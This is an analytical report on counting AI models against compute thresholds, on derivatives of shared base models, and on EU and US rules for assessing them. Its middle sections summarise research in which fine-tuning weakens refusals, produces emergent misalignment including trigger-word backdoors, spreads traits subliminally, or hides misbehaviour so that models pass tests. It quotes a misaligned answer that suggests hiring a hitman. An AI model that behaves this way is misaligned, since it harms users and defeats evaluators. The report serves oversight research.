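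The two forecasts are close for 2026 but differ widely for 2027. In Kumar and Manning's calculation, the number of new models in each size band stays about the same every year. In Epoch AI's, the number of notable models grows by 18% a year, and most of the additional models are well below the frontier. These smaller models don't affect the count while 10^26 FLOP is near the frontier, but many of them will by 2030, when Epoch AI expects 10^26 FLOP to be an average amount. Kumar and Manning also assume that training's share of compute falls in 2027, which leaves less compute for new models.

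Each team tested its method against past years. All the counts for 2020 to 2023 fell within Kumar and Manning's 90% intervals, but this is a weak test because they built the forecast with data from the same years. Their median for the end of 2024 was 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, close to the 24 that Epoch AI had found, but they had set the size of that year's largest training run to its observed value. Epoch AI ran a stricter test, using only data up to 2022 to predict how many new models would pass each of four thresholds in 2024. Its predictions were off by five models on average, and by 8.5 when it used only data up to 2019.

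Epoch AI also checked whether there would be enough electricity. It first assumed a $300 billion cluster in 2030, but lowered the figure to $200 billion because the power needed to train all the models looked unreasonably high. The median scenario still requires about 50 gigawatts for training, roughly half of what forecasters expect all AI data centres to use in 2030. The aggressive scenario requires 700 gigawatts, so its forecast of 528 models is better read as an upper limit.

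### Why a fixed threshold catches more models every year

A simplified version of Kumar and Manning's calculation, which is not in their paper, explains the pattern in their results. Suppose that developers spend an amount of compute T on training in a year, and that the largest run takes a share s of it. The models within a factor of ten of that run use 0.9T between them. If their sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each uses 0.39sT on average, so their number is

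0.9T / 0.39sT ≈ 2.3/s

At s = 16%, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, this gives about 15 models. The next band down gets a tenth of the compute, but its models are also a tenth of the size, so it too contains about 15. If the largest run uses L FLOP, the number of new models above a threshold X is therefore

n = (2.3/s) × log₁₀(L/X)

With a fixed threshold, X stays the same while L grows about fourfold a year. This adds 0.6 to the logarithm each year, so each year brings about nine more new models than the year before. Kumar and Manning's medians imply nearly the same increase, with 22 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. If evaluators could test only 22 models a year, the share of new models they could test would fall from 100% in 2025 to 46% in 2028.

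A threshold can also move with the frontier, for example by covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date. L/X is then always 10, and n stays at about 15 however large the runs become. Kumar and Manning's full calculation gives a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35 over the period. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* uses a stricter version of the same idea, defining a model as "frontier" if it is among the ten largest by training compute when it is released.

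The count under a relative threshold stays steady only if s, the largest run's share of all training compute, stays steady. At most two developers can train a model of the largest size if s is half, but up to 20 can if s is 5%, and the formula then gives 46 models within a factor of ten of the largest. A relative threshold therefore limits evaluators' work when everyone's training runs grow together, but not when cheaper or shared training brings many more developers close to the frontier.

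Kumar and Manning chose a distribution of s that favours low values because they expect more developers to join. With the even distribution they used for past years, the median was between 9 and 12 models a year. The increase to about 15 therefore comes from their assumption, although 15 isn't far from the average of 13 models a year that developers released from 2020 to 2023.

### Old abilities under a relative threshold

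Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply that developers will release 142 models above 10^25 FLOP between 2025 and 2028, but only about 60 within a factor of ten of the largest run. A threshold set relative to the largest run would leave out the other 80 or so, some of which will have used more compute than any model released in 2024. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could help somebody make a weapon in 2025, an equally capable model could do so in 2028. The largest run would probably exceed 10^28 FLOP by then, which would put the second model far below the threshold.

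Better algorithms shorten the time for which a relative threshold covers an ability. If the largest run grows fivefold a year and the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the ratio between them grows 30-fold a year. An ability that first appears in the largest run then needs less than a tenth of the frontier's compute after about eight months. A fixed threshold also stops covering abilities, but more slowly. With the same sixfold annual fall, an ability that first requires 10^26 FLOP needs less than 10^25 after about 15 months.

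One defence of the relative threshold is that models below it add little marginal risk. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model six or seven months behind closed ones in cyberattack and related skills in October 2026. Attackers may therefore already be able to download a model with such a skill by the time the skill falls below the relative threshold, and testing another model that has it would achieve little. This defence is weaker if no open-weight model has the skill, or if the new model is misaligned in a way that earlier ones were not.

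Kumar and Manning leave the choice open because it depends on whether danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from closeness to the frontier. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) proposes that regulators and expert groups review thresholds regularly and adjust them. A regulator could then raise a threshold once tests show that the models below it pose little danger, rather than automatically whenever someone trains a larger model.

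### The forecasts against 2026

A direct check would require an up-to-date count, which developers have made harder to produce. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, amount of data or length of training for several of their largest models, according to the United Nations University. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers reveal about their models, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* notes that scores were lower in categories such as data and compute. Any count for 2026 would have to rely more on guesses from test scores than the 2025 list did, and those guesses become less reliable as algorithms improve.

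Some of the assumptions can be checked separately. Epoch AI's extrapolation implied 88 notable models in 2025, including those whose compute is unknown. An Analytics Drift article on Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 95. The figures are close, but the counting rules may differ. Epoch AI's forecast counts a model and any versions its developer makes by training it further as one model. BestHub's summary of the index, *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*, credits OpenAI alone with 19 models in 2025, which suggests that the index uses a looser rule.

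Kumar and Manning assumed that compute grows 4.1-fold a year across the whole field, which looks roughly right for the largest developers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year, as Epoch AI assumes in its forecast, their compute grows about 5.2-fold and 3.9-fold a year. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth of 4.1-fold could continue for a while if a rising share of the world's chips went to AI work, but not indefinitely.

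It's less clear how much of this compute goes into training models for release. Kumar and Manning assume 40% for 2026, whereas another model they cite, also from Epoch AI, put training's share at 90% in 2024. If companies now use more of their compute to run models and experiments, there could be fewer large models than either forecast predicts, even though total compute has grown as expected.

The number of developers is even harder to forecast, and Epoch AI leaves it for future work. At the 2025 ratio of 33 models to 12 developers, 165 models by the end of 2028 would come from 60 developers. The actual number will probably be lower because established companies keep adding models. BestHub attributes 49 of the notable models of 2025, about half of the total, to OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Anthropic.

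Far more companies develop general-purpose models at lower levels of compute. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that in August 2026 the Commission's AI Office sent formal questions to more than 30 AI companies that had not published summaries of their training data. That number excludes developers that had already published a summary. The number of developers affects coverage even when the number of models stays the same, because an evaluator can ask one company to test all ten of its models in the same way but may need ten separate arrangements with ten companies that have one model each.

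### What the counts leave out

Counts of notable models are less complete further below the frontier. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP in 2025. Only 156 of them were notable, and only 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. Its forecasts for levels a hundred or a thousand times below the largest run could therefore be too low by a factor of four or more. Most models that small groups train themselves, such as Covenant-72B, would fall into this range.

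The counts mostly exclude derived models. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-R1 as the same model as DeepSeek-V3, from which DeepSeek made it, and does not separately count versions of Llama 3.1-405B that others have fine-tuned. This avoids counting thousands of near-copies, but Epoch AI concedes that some variants could be significant. R1 is a good example, because the additional training turned V3 into a reasoning model. Experiments are needed to find out how often a derived model has hazards that its base lacks.

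Nobody outside a company can count the models it keeps secret. Rahman and colleagues do not know how many such models exist, but they point to cybersecurity products, whose makers rarely describe the models inside them, and to laboratories that may train large models without announcing them. The public can't misuse an unreleased model, but its developer may use it widely, and it can still be misaligned or stolen.

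Counts of models above a high compute threshold leave out models trained efficiently enough to fall below it, however capable they are. Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, and none is by DeepSeek or Alibaba, although both are leading developers of open-weight models. As training becomes more efficient, the number of models above 10^25 FLOP could therefore level off while the number with a given dangerous capability keeps rising.

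The forecasts can also overstate how many models one regulator must deal with. They include models that developers offer only in other countries, and they do not account for the possibility that regulation will discourage some developers from crossing a threshold.

### Developers that use public computing power

Some new developers get their compute from a government. How the government divides that compute determines whether evaluators have one more model to test or several.

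South Korea began with a competition to build "sovereign" models, meaning models that the country controls. In August 2025 its Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. The government provided LG and Upstage with about 500 Nvidia B200 chips each and NC AI with about 1,000 of the older H200s, while Naver and SK Telecom used their own machines. All five teams had presented models by the end of the year. In January 2026 the ministry dropped Naver and NC AI, and in February it added another start-up, Motif Technologies.

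The Korean programme produced at least five models, although several of the companies had built language models before and might have trained new ones anyway. The ministry wanted teams to train their models from scratch, and Naver's entry failed partly because one component used weights from Alibaba's Qwen. Training from scratch makes shared faults less likely, but it leaves evaluators without a common base model to test.

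India spreads its support more widely. The government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about 10,372 crore rupees ($1.25 billion), and has since made more than 38,000 chips available at subsidised prices. By late 2025 it had selected 12 groups to develop models, including the start-up Sarvam AI, which was to receive 4,096 H100 chips for six months. If those chips ran at 20% to 60% of their rated speed, the range that Epoch AI uses, they could perform between 1.3 × 10^25 and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in that time.

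Sarvam could therefore have crossed the 10^25 threshold by using the whole grant for a single training run. Instead, it presented two models in February 2026, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Other groups in the programme, including BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, were developing their own models. Public money in this programme increases the number of developers, since many recipients are start-ups and universities that could not have rented so many chips at market prices.

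Switzerland pooled its effort. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, worked with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre to train Apertus on up to 4,096 chips of the Alps supercomputer. They released it in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and published the weights, the code and the means to reconstruct the training data. The larger version learned from 15 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb took

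6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 13 times as much as Covenant-72B but still below 10^25. In this case, cost sharing produced one family of models, and the institutions behind it are easy to identify, but others can still build further models on it.

These programmes have so far changed the number of developers more than the distribution of compute. For 2025, BestHub lists 50 notable models from the United States, 31 from China, five from South Korea, and none from India or Switzerland. Poleg finds in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would therefore miss most publicly funded models for now, although their developers are much easier to find than the members of an anonymous collective.

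## Experiments on models derived from a shared base

The most common way to share the cost of training is to build on a model someone else has paid for. In August 2026 Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, and 82,506 derived from Google's, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). The article's ratios imply about 58,000 derived from Meta's models, including 32,000 from Llama. The Hugging Face report, as quoted by Constellation Research, puts growth at 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day. That is about 70,000 a year, over 2,000 times the 32 new models above 10^25 FLOP that Kumar and Manning forecast for 2026.

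The totals depend heavily on the counting rule. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, gives Alibaba's own figure of more than 300,000 derivatives. In March Hugging Face (2026) counted 113,000, or over 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* dates the 113,000 to mid-2025. But working back from the August total at 180 to 210 new derivatives a day gives 107,000 to 113,000 at the start of 2026, so probably either the mid-2025 date is too early or the August total and the 113,000 follow different counting rules.

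*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) uses a stricter rule. It counts only derivatives of about 1,500 well-known language models, requires more than five downloads, and excludes files that merely convert a model to another format. On this count, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. A thorough test of the Qwen family would therefore be relevant to most new derivatives, and a fault that testers missed could reach most of them too.

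Many derivatives differ little from the model they came from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations. Of the 18 made directly from IBM's model, 13 were quantised copies, which store the same weights less precisely to save memory, and five were fine-tuned. Most models also reach few people. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that only 851,000 of 1.88 million models had at least 200 downloads, and that these accounted for 97.6% of all downloads.

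Even so, tens of thousands of fine-tuned models remain. Whether each needs its own assessment depends on how much fine-tuning can change a model that has already passed its tests.

### Harmless training that weakens refusals

Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests before they release it. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and others showed that fine-tuning can weaken this training even when the user means no harm. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary collections of instructions and answers, then sent them harmful requests. Training on one such collection raised the share of harmful responses from under 1% to about 16% for Llama, and from around 5% to about 32% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

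More recent work finds a smaller effect. A 2025 study by Rim and others, cited in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), found that harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in dense models, which use all their parameters for every word. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters at a time, were less vulnerable.

A derived model can therefore fail a refusal test that its base passed. This adds little to what a malicious user can do, because anyone who wants an open-weight model without safeguards can already get one. It matters more to a company that fine-tunes a model for its customers and assumes the original safeguards still work.

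### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also make a model give harmful answers to innocent questions. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to eight selected questions unrelated to programming, while the original GPT-4o never did. One answer advised a user who was tired of their husband to consider hiring a hitman. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%. Betley and colleagues, who first reported the effect in February 2025, call it emergent misalignment.

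Betley and colleagues ran three controls to find the cause. The effect did not appear when they trained a model on secure code, when they trained it to comply with harmful requests, or when they trained it on the same insecure code but the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. They therefore suspect that the model learns from the intention the answers imply as well as from their content. If they are right, an evaluator can't judge a derived model by searching its training data for dangerous material, because the same code caused the effect in one data set but not in another.

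The fault is also easy to miss in testing. The models trained on insecure code typically still refused openly harmful requests, so a refusal test would not have caught them. Betley and colleagues also produced models that misbehaved only when a particular word appeared in the request. Misaligned answers became more frequent when the question asked for an answer formatted as Python code, like the training examples, even in models that had seemed unaffected by the ordinary questions.

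Training on flawed data other than insecure code can also make a model broadly misaligned. The experiments in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with deliberately wrong answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on the wrong answers from any one field. Subtle errors, which a careless developer is more likely to overlook, had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones. But few developers would gather such bad data by accident. Most of these data sets consisted of text that a model had written for the experiment, and Betley and colleagues cite a finding that at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before the effect appeared.

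Fine-tuning on different kinds of bad data may change a model in similar ways. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three models, fine-tuned on medicine, finance and sports respectively. The experimenters asked each model 168 questions from outside these fields, eight times each, and 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the answers were misaligned. They also selected 50 pairs of answers, one harmful and one harmless, from the medical model's output. Fine-tuning had raised the relative probability of the harmful answer in all 50 pairs for the finance model and in 49 for the sports model. The way the pairs were selected could have affected this result, but in a separate set of ten pairs, fine-tuning had the same effect on nine for every model. A test that detects misalignment in one derived model may therefore work on others.

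### How often it happens

Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the effect in 12 open-weight models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained each model on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. They did this twice with different random seeds, which determine the chance elements of training. The models completed each of 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with over 200 billion parameters, scored significantly worse after training on insecure code in both runs. Three others did so in one run.

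That inconsistency matters for oversight because an evaluator can reach different verdicts on two models with the same base, data and training procedure. It shouldn't be overstated, though, because the two runs differed mainly in the size of the loss. Llama-3.1-70B lost 0.99 points in one run and 2.06 in the other, and only the larger loss was statistically significant.

The results also suggest that the 20% figure for GPT-4o is high. Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions because they produced interesting behaviour. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the rate on 48 questions fixed in advance was 6%.

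Size is not a reliable guide to how vulnerable a model is. Betley and colleagues cite experiments in which bad medical, financial or sports advice caused misalignment in models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, at rates of up to 40%. If large models are nonetheless the most vulnerable, most derivatives are in less danger, because people mainly use small ones. Lambert and Brand find that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of downloads.

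In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. When they controlled for answer length, earlier evidence that a little good data quickly realigns a model largely disappeared. A developer who tries to repair a derived model this way should therefore retest it.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the broadest comparison, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 data sets known to cause misalignment. For 12 of these data sets, they also trained control models on the same questions with good answers. They tested the resulting 200 models with 3,202 items on eight kinds of behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and help with weapons, leaving out items on the subject of the training data. The control models showed almost no increase in misalignment.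 This suggests that ordinary derivatives trained on sound data mostly stay as well aligned as the model they started from, at least under one fairly gentle training procedure with a single seed.

Domingues and colleagues also found that models with the same overall rate of misaligned answers could misbehave in very different ways. A single score is therefore not enough to show that two models derived from the same base are equally dangerous.

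Researchers disagree about whether developers can avoid misalignment by stopping training sooner. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, the models learned the coding task first and became misaligned later. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping in time to avoid it would have preserved at least 90% of the new skill. Betley and colleagues tracked a different model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, over about 300 training steps and concluded that early stopping was not a simple remedy, because performance on the task kept improving after misalignment had begun. Even if Schreiber and Goldstein are right, developers would still have to test each model for misalignment during training to know when to stop.

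### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and others described subliminal learning, a way for models with the same base to influence one another that inspecting the data would not reveal. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it generate unrelated data, such as sequences of numbers. Then they fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how the student sometimes picked up the trait, naming the cat as its favourite animal and even exclaiming "Purrfect!" In one experiment with owls, the share of answers in which GPT-4.1 nano named the owl rose from 12% to over 60%. Cloud and others found that misalignment could spread in the same way.

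The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student had different bases. A simplified version of their mathematical argument explains why. Suppose that both models start with the same parameters, θ, and that the teacher acquires its trait through a small change, d. On any given input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by approximately J × d, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to each parameter. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by

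η Jᵀ J d

where η is the size of the step. Multiplying this change by d shows how far the student moves in the teacher's direction:

d · (η Jᵀ J d) = η |J d|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If the two models have different bases, the same parameter does different things in each, so the argument fails. Even when the argument holds, it guarantees only the direction of the movement, and the movement could be too small to matter.

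*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of additional weights. If that is correct, developers who retrain all of a model's weights face less risk. But LoRA is popular because it makes fine-tuning cheap, so many derived models would still be at risk. The argument covers only open-weight models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

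Because of subliminal learning, a derivative model's training history matters to evaluators. A model trained on the outputs of a misaligned model that shares its base deserves suspicion even if those outputs look harmless.

### Distillation without the first developer's consent

Anyone who can send requests to a model can collect its answers and train another model on them, which is called distillation. The owner of the second model benefits from the first developer's spending without contributing to it, a form of cost sharing that the first developer may not have agreed to. Many companies forbid distillation in their terms of use. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models.

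Chan and colleagues noted in 2023 that researchers disagreed about how much ability a small model gains from distillation, which means training it on a stronger model's answers. Some found that distillation greatly improved the small model, while others found that it improved the style of the model's answers but did little for their accuracy.

Later results support the optimists, at least for reasoning. In January 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its own model R1. The fine-tuned model solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base by trial and error, as it had trained R1, the resulting model solved 47%. Testing Qwen2.5-32B alone would have given little warning of the fine-tuned model's improvement, and measuring that model's training compute would not have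 revealed it either.

Safeguards are less likely than abilities to carry over from a teacher model to its student. The student learns from the answers that its developer chooses to collect, and a developer who wants a model that is good at mathematics has no reason to include requests that the teacher refuses. Subliminal learning is also unlikely to pass on the teacher's safe behavior if the two models have different bases. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a student is as safe as its teacher, and should consider the teacher's abilities as well as those of the student's base.

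### Merged models

Merging combines models that already exist, usually without further training. In the simplest method, one takes two models fine-tuned from the same base and averages their weights:

θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

The number λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much each model contributes to a merge. Laufer and colleagues find that merges are considerably rarer than other kinds of derived model, but a group could use merging to combine specialist models into a more general one.

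Hasan Hammoud and others tested several popular merging methods in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024). The merged models acquired the knowledge of their specialist parents, but a single misaligned parent could make the merged model misaligned even when most of the parents were safe. Including examples of safe behaviour in the data that guided the merge made the merged models better aligned.

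Separate tests of both parents also can't rule out dangerous capabilities in the merged model. A merged model can perform a task in a language that only one of its parents could use, and it could likewise combine half of a dangerous skill from each parent.

### Models that make the same mistakes

With so many derived models, evaluators will have to use other models for much of the testing. This works less well when the checking model and the tested model make the same mistakes, because the checking model is then less likely to detect them.

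In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and others compared the mistakes of over 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. But large, accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

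Shashwat Goel and others reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They measured similarity by how far two models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, they give the same answer about 65% of the time. If they instead agree 80% of the time, κ is about 0.42. The published version of κ also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option. Goel and others found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved.

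Correlated errors make a second check less useful. Suppose, in an example that is not from either paper, that two checking models each miss 20% of hazardous models. If their misses are independent, both miss 4% of hazardous models. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 12%, so the second check catches only 40% of the hazardous models that the first misses.

These studies measured mistakes on questions with known answers, and the mistakes of safety tests might be more or less correlated. It is still sensible to choose a judge from a different family than the model being tested. Betley and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, which could have made the scores too lenient. Domingues and colleagues used two judges, one from OpenAI and one from Meta. Choosing a judge from another family helps less if the best models of all companies increasingly share blind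 spots. Qwen's dominance also makes it harder to check its derivatives with an independent open-weight judge, since many available judges are based on Qwen.

### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

There would be less need to test every derivative if the base model's safeguards were permanent. Chan and colleagues called for research on such safeguards and cited a 2023 experiment by Peter Henderson and others, which showed that a developer can, in principle, make a model as hard to adapt to a chosen harmful task as an untrained one. Chan and colleagues also mentioned machine unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model.

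In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa and others published a method that kept safeguards in place through hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Later that year, Xiangyu Qi and others re-examined such methods and found that modest changes to the test procedure could make the protection fail. They warned that these evaluations can easily make safeguards look more durable than they are.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the base model has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and others removed texts related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. They lost none of the unrelated abilities that the researchers measured. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in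 the prompt, for example by a search tool.

By the usual rule of thumb, that much fine-tuning takes

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP

which is less than AlphaFold took to train. The protection would deter a casual user better than a well-funded group. Filtering also can't help with bases that developers have already released, and it suits only knowledge that a model can do without. A model for programmers can hardly be ignorant of software flaws.

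None of this addresses misalignment that arises during fine-tuning. One method changes the training data so that the model is less likely to generalise from bad examples. Schreiber and Goldstein report that it reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to 3%, but that suitable requests could bring much of the behaviour back. Domingues and colleagues cite 2026 work by Dubiński and others in which some remedies only hid the problem, so the models passed the standard tests but still misbehaved in particular contexts. An overseer who relies on those tests would be worse off with such a remedy than with none.

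### What a test of the base can cover

A test of the base is most informative about dangerous capabilities. Evaluators can fine-tune the base to see how dangerous it could become, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss in 2025. If their best attempt falls well short of a dangerous level, a volunteer with less money and skill is unlikely to make a more dangerous model from the same base, and evaluators could reasonably skip testing most of its derivatives. Developers can later exceed the evaluators' result by training a derivative with a stronger teacher model, merging it with another specialist model or using a better training method than the evaluators had, so evaluators would need to repeat the test for widely used bases.

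A shared base model is a much weaker guide to its derivatives' refusals and misalignment than to their abilities, because fine-tuning can change refusals and misalignment without adding any new ability. The base may still offer some guidance. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity while reading test questions before narrow fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answers to them would be afterwards. Evaluators might use this to choose the questions on which derivatives are most likely to fail, but they would still have to test the derivatives on those questions.

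There may also be an easier way to find suspicious derivatives. Schreiber and Goldstein cite 2025 work by Fierro and Roger, who compared the change in a model's weights during fine-tuning with a direction associated with misalignment, and could detect misalignment without prompting the model. The evidence so far is limited to models with 7 billion parameters. But the method suits open-weight models, since an evaluator can download both the base and the derivative and subtract the base's weights from the derivative's.

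The shared base can also be a fine-tuned model rather than the original pretrained one. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) maps 143 models in the Qwen2.5-7B family, and the one with the most connections is Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Evaluators should test the models that other developers build on, and a large family may have several.

Download counts could help in deciding which derivatives to examine individually. Longpre and colleagues took the 200 most-downloaded models of every week from June 2020 to August 2025. These 2,875 models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. (Hugging Face attributes the same share to only 200 models, apparently by confusing the weekly number with the total.) The sample averages about 560 new models a year, which could feasibly be tested automatically, even if experts could not examine them all thoroughly. Selecting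 by downloads would cover the models that reach the most people, but it would address exposure more than hazard, because a malicious user needs only one copy of an obscure model.

Evaluators can apply a base model's results to a derived model only if they know which base it came from. Developers supply this information themselves, and Laufer and colleagues find that documentation gets shorter with each generation, and that a parent's description is on average twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derived models have descriptions that contain a phrase such as "automatically generated". Few of those descriptions are likely to show whether the training data came from a stronger or misaligned teacher.

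## Legal texts on who must assess a jointly or cheaply trained model

Whether anyone must test a model for danger depends mostly on how much compute was used to train it and, in some American states, also on its developer's revenue. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since 2 August 2026. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is also in force. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. A 2023 presidential order set a nationwide reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in the United States, but a later order revoked it in January 2025 (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

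| Law | Condition | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Over 10^23 FLOP, and generates language, or images or video from text | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| EU, systemic risk | Over 10^25 FLOP, or designated by the Commission | The same, plus evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| California, frontier developer | Over 10^26 operations | Basic report on each new model, incident reports |
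| California, large frontier developer | Over 10^26 operations and over $500 million in yearly revenue | The same, plus a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |

New York and Illinois use the same compute and revenue figures as California.

### The European Union's two levels

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data, and it is only an indication that a model falls under the rules. A model that can only transcribe speech stays outside them even at 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile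 model can fall under them with less than 10^23.

At this level the developer must document the results of its evaluations but doesn't have to look for dangerous capabilities. That duty begins at 10^25 FLOP, where the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". The developer must test the model, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Since developers plan their compute in advance, the notice can be due before training starts. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

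A developer whose model exceeds the EU's fixed threshold of 10^25 training FLOP can ask for an exemption by arguing that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission expects the most advanced models to improve over time, so a model that would have led the field in 2023 might qualify for the exemption in 2026. As with a relative compute threshold, a model with a dangerous ability can drop out of scope merely because better models exist. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the request, and the Commission won't accept a model's safeguards as grounds for exempting it.

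### Adding up compute from several sources

The 10^25 threshold applies to the model's total compute. The guidelines don't divide that total among the parties who supplied it, so ten members of a consortium can't each claim to have stayed below the threshold. Developers must count the compute used for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating training data that isn't public. If they generate 100 examples and keep the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. They can leave out compute used to test the finished model or to run experiments that only taught their staff something. The guidelines allow the estimate to be off by up to 30%.

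The developer of a merged model adds up the compute of the models that went into it. Merging two models trained separately with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each takes almost no compute, but the merged model would count as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. The guidelines do not explain whether the compute for a base model shared by both counts once or twice.

The rules treat distillation more leniently. A developer who trains a student model on a teacher model's answers counts the compute used to generate those answers, unless they are public, but not the compute used to train the teacher. A student can therefore acquire much of a leading model's skill while staying well below 10^25 FLOP.

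### Who counts as the provider

The AI Act places its duties on the provider, meaning the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. This holds whether or not the provider charges for the model and wherever the provider is based. Uploading the weights to a public website can count as putting the model on the market, and the provider is then the developer, not the website's owner.

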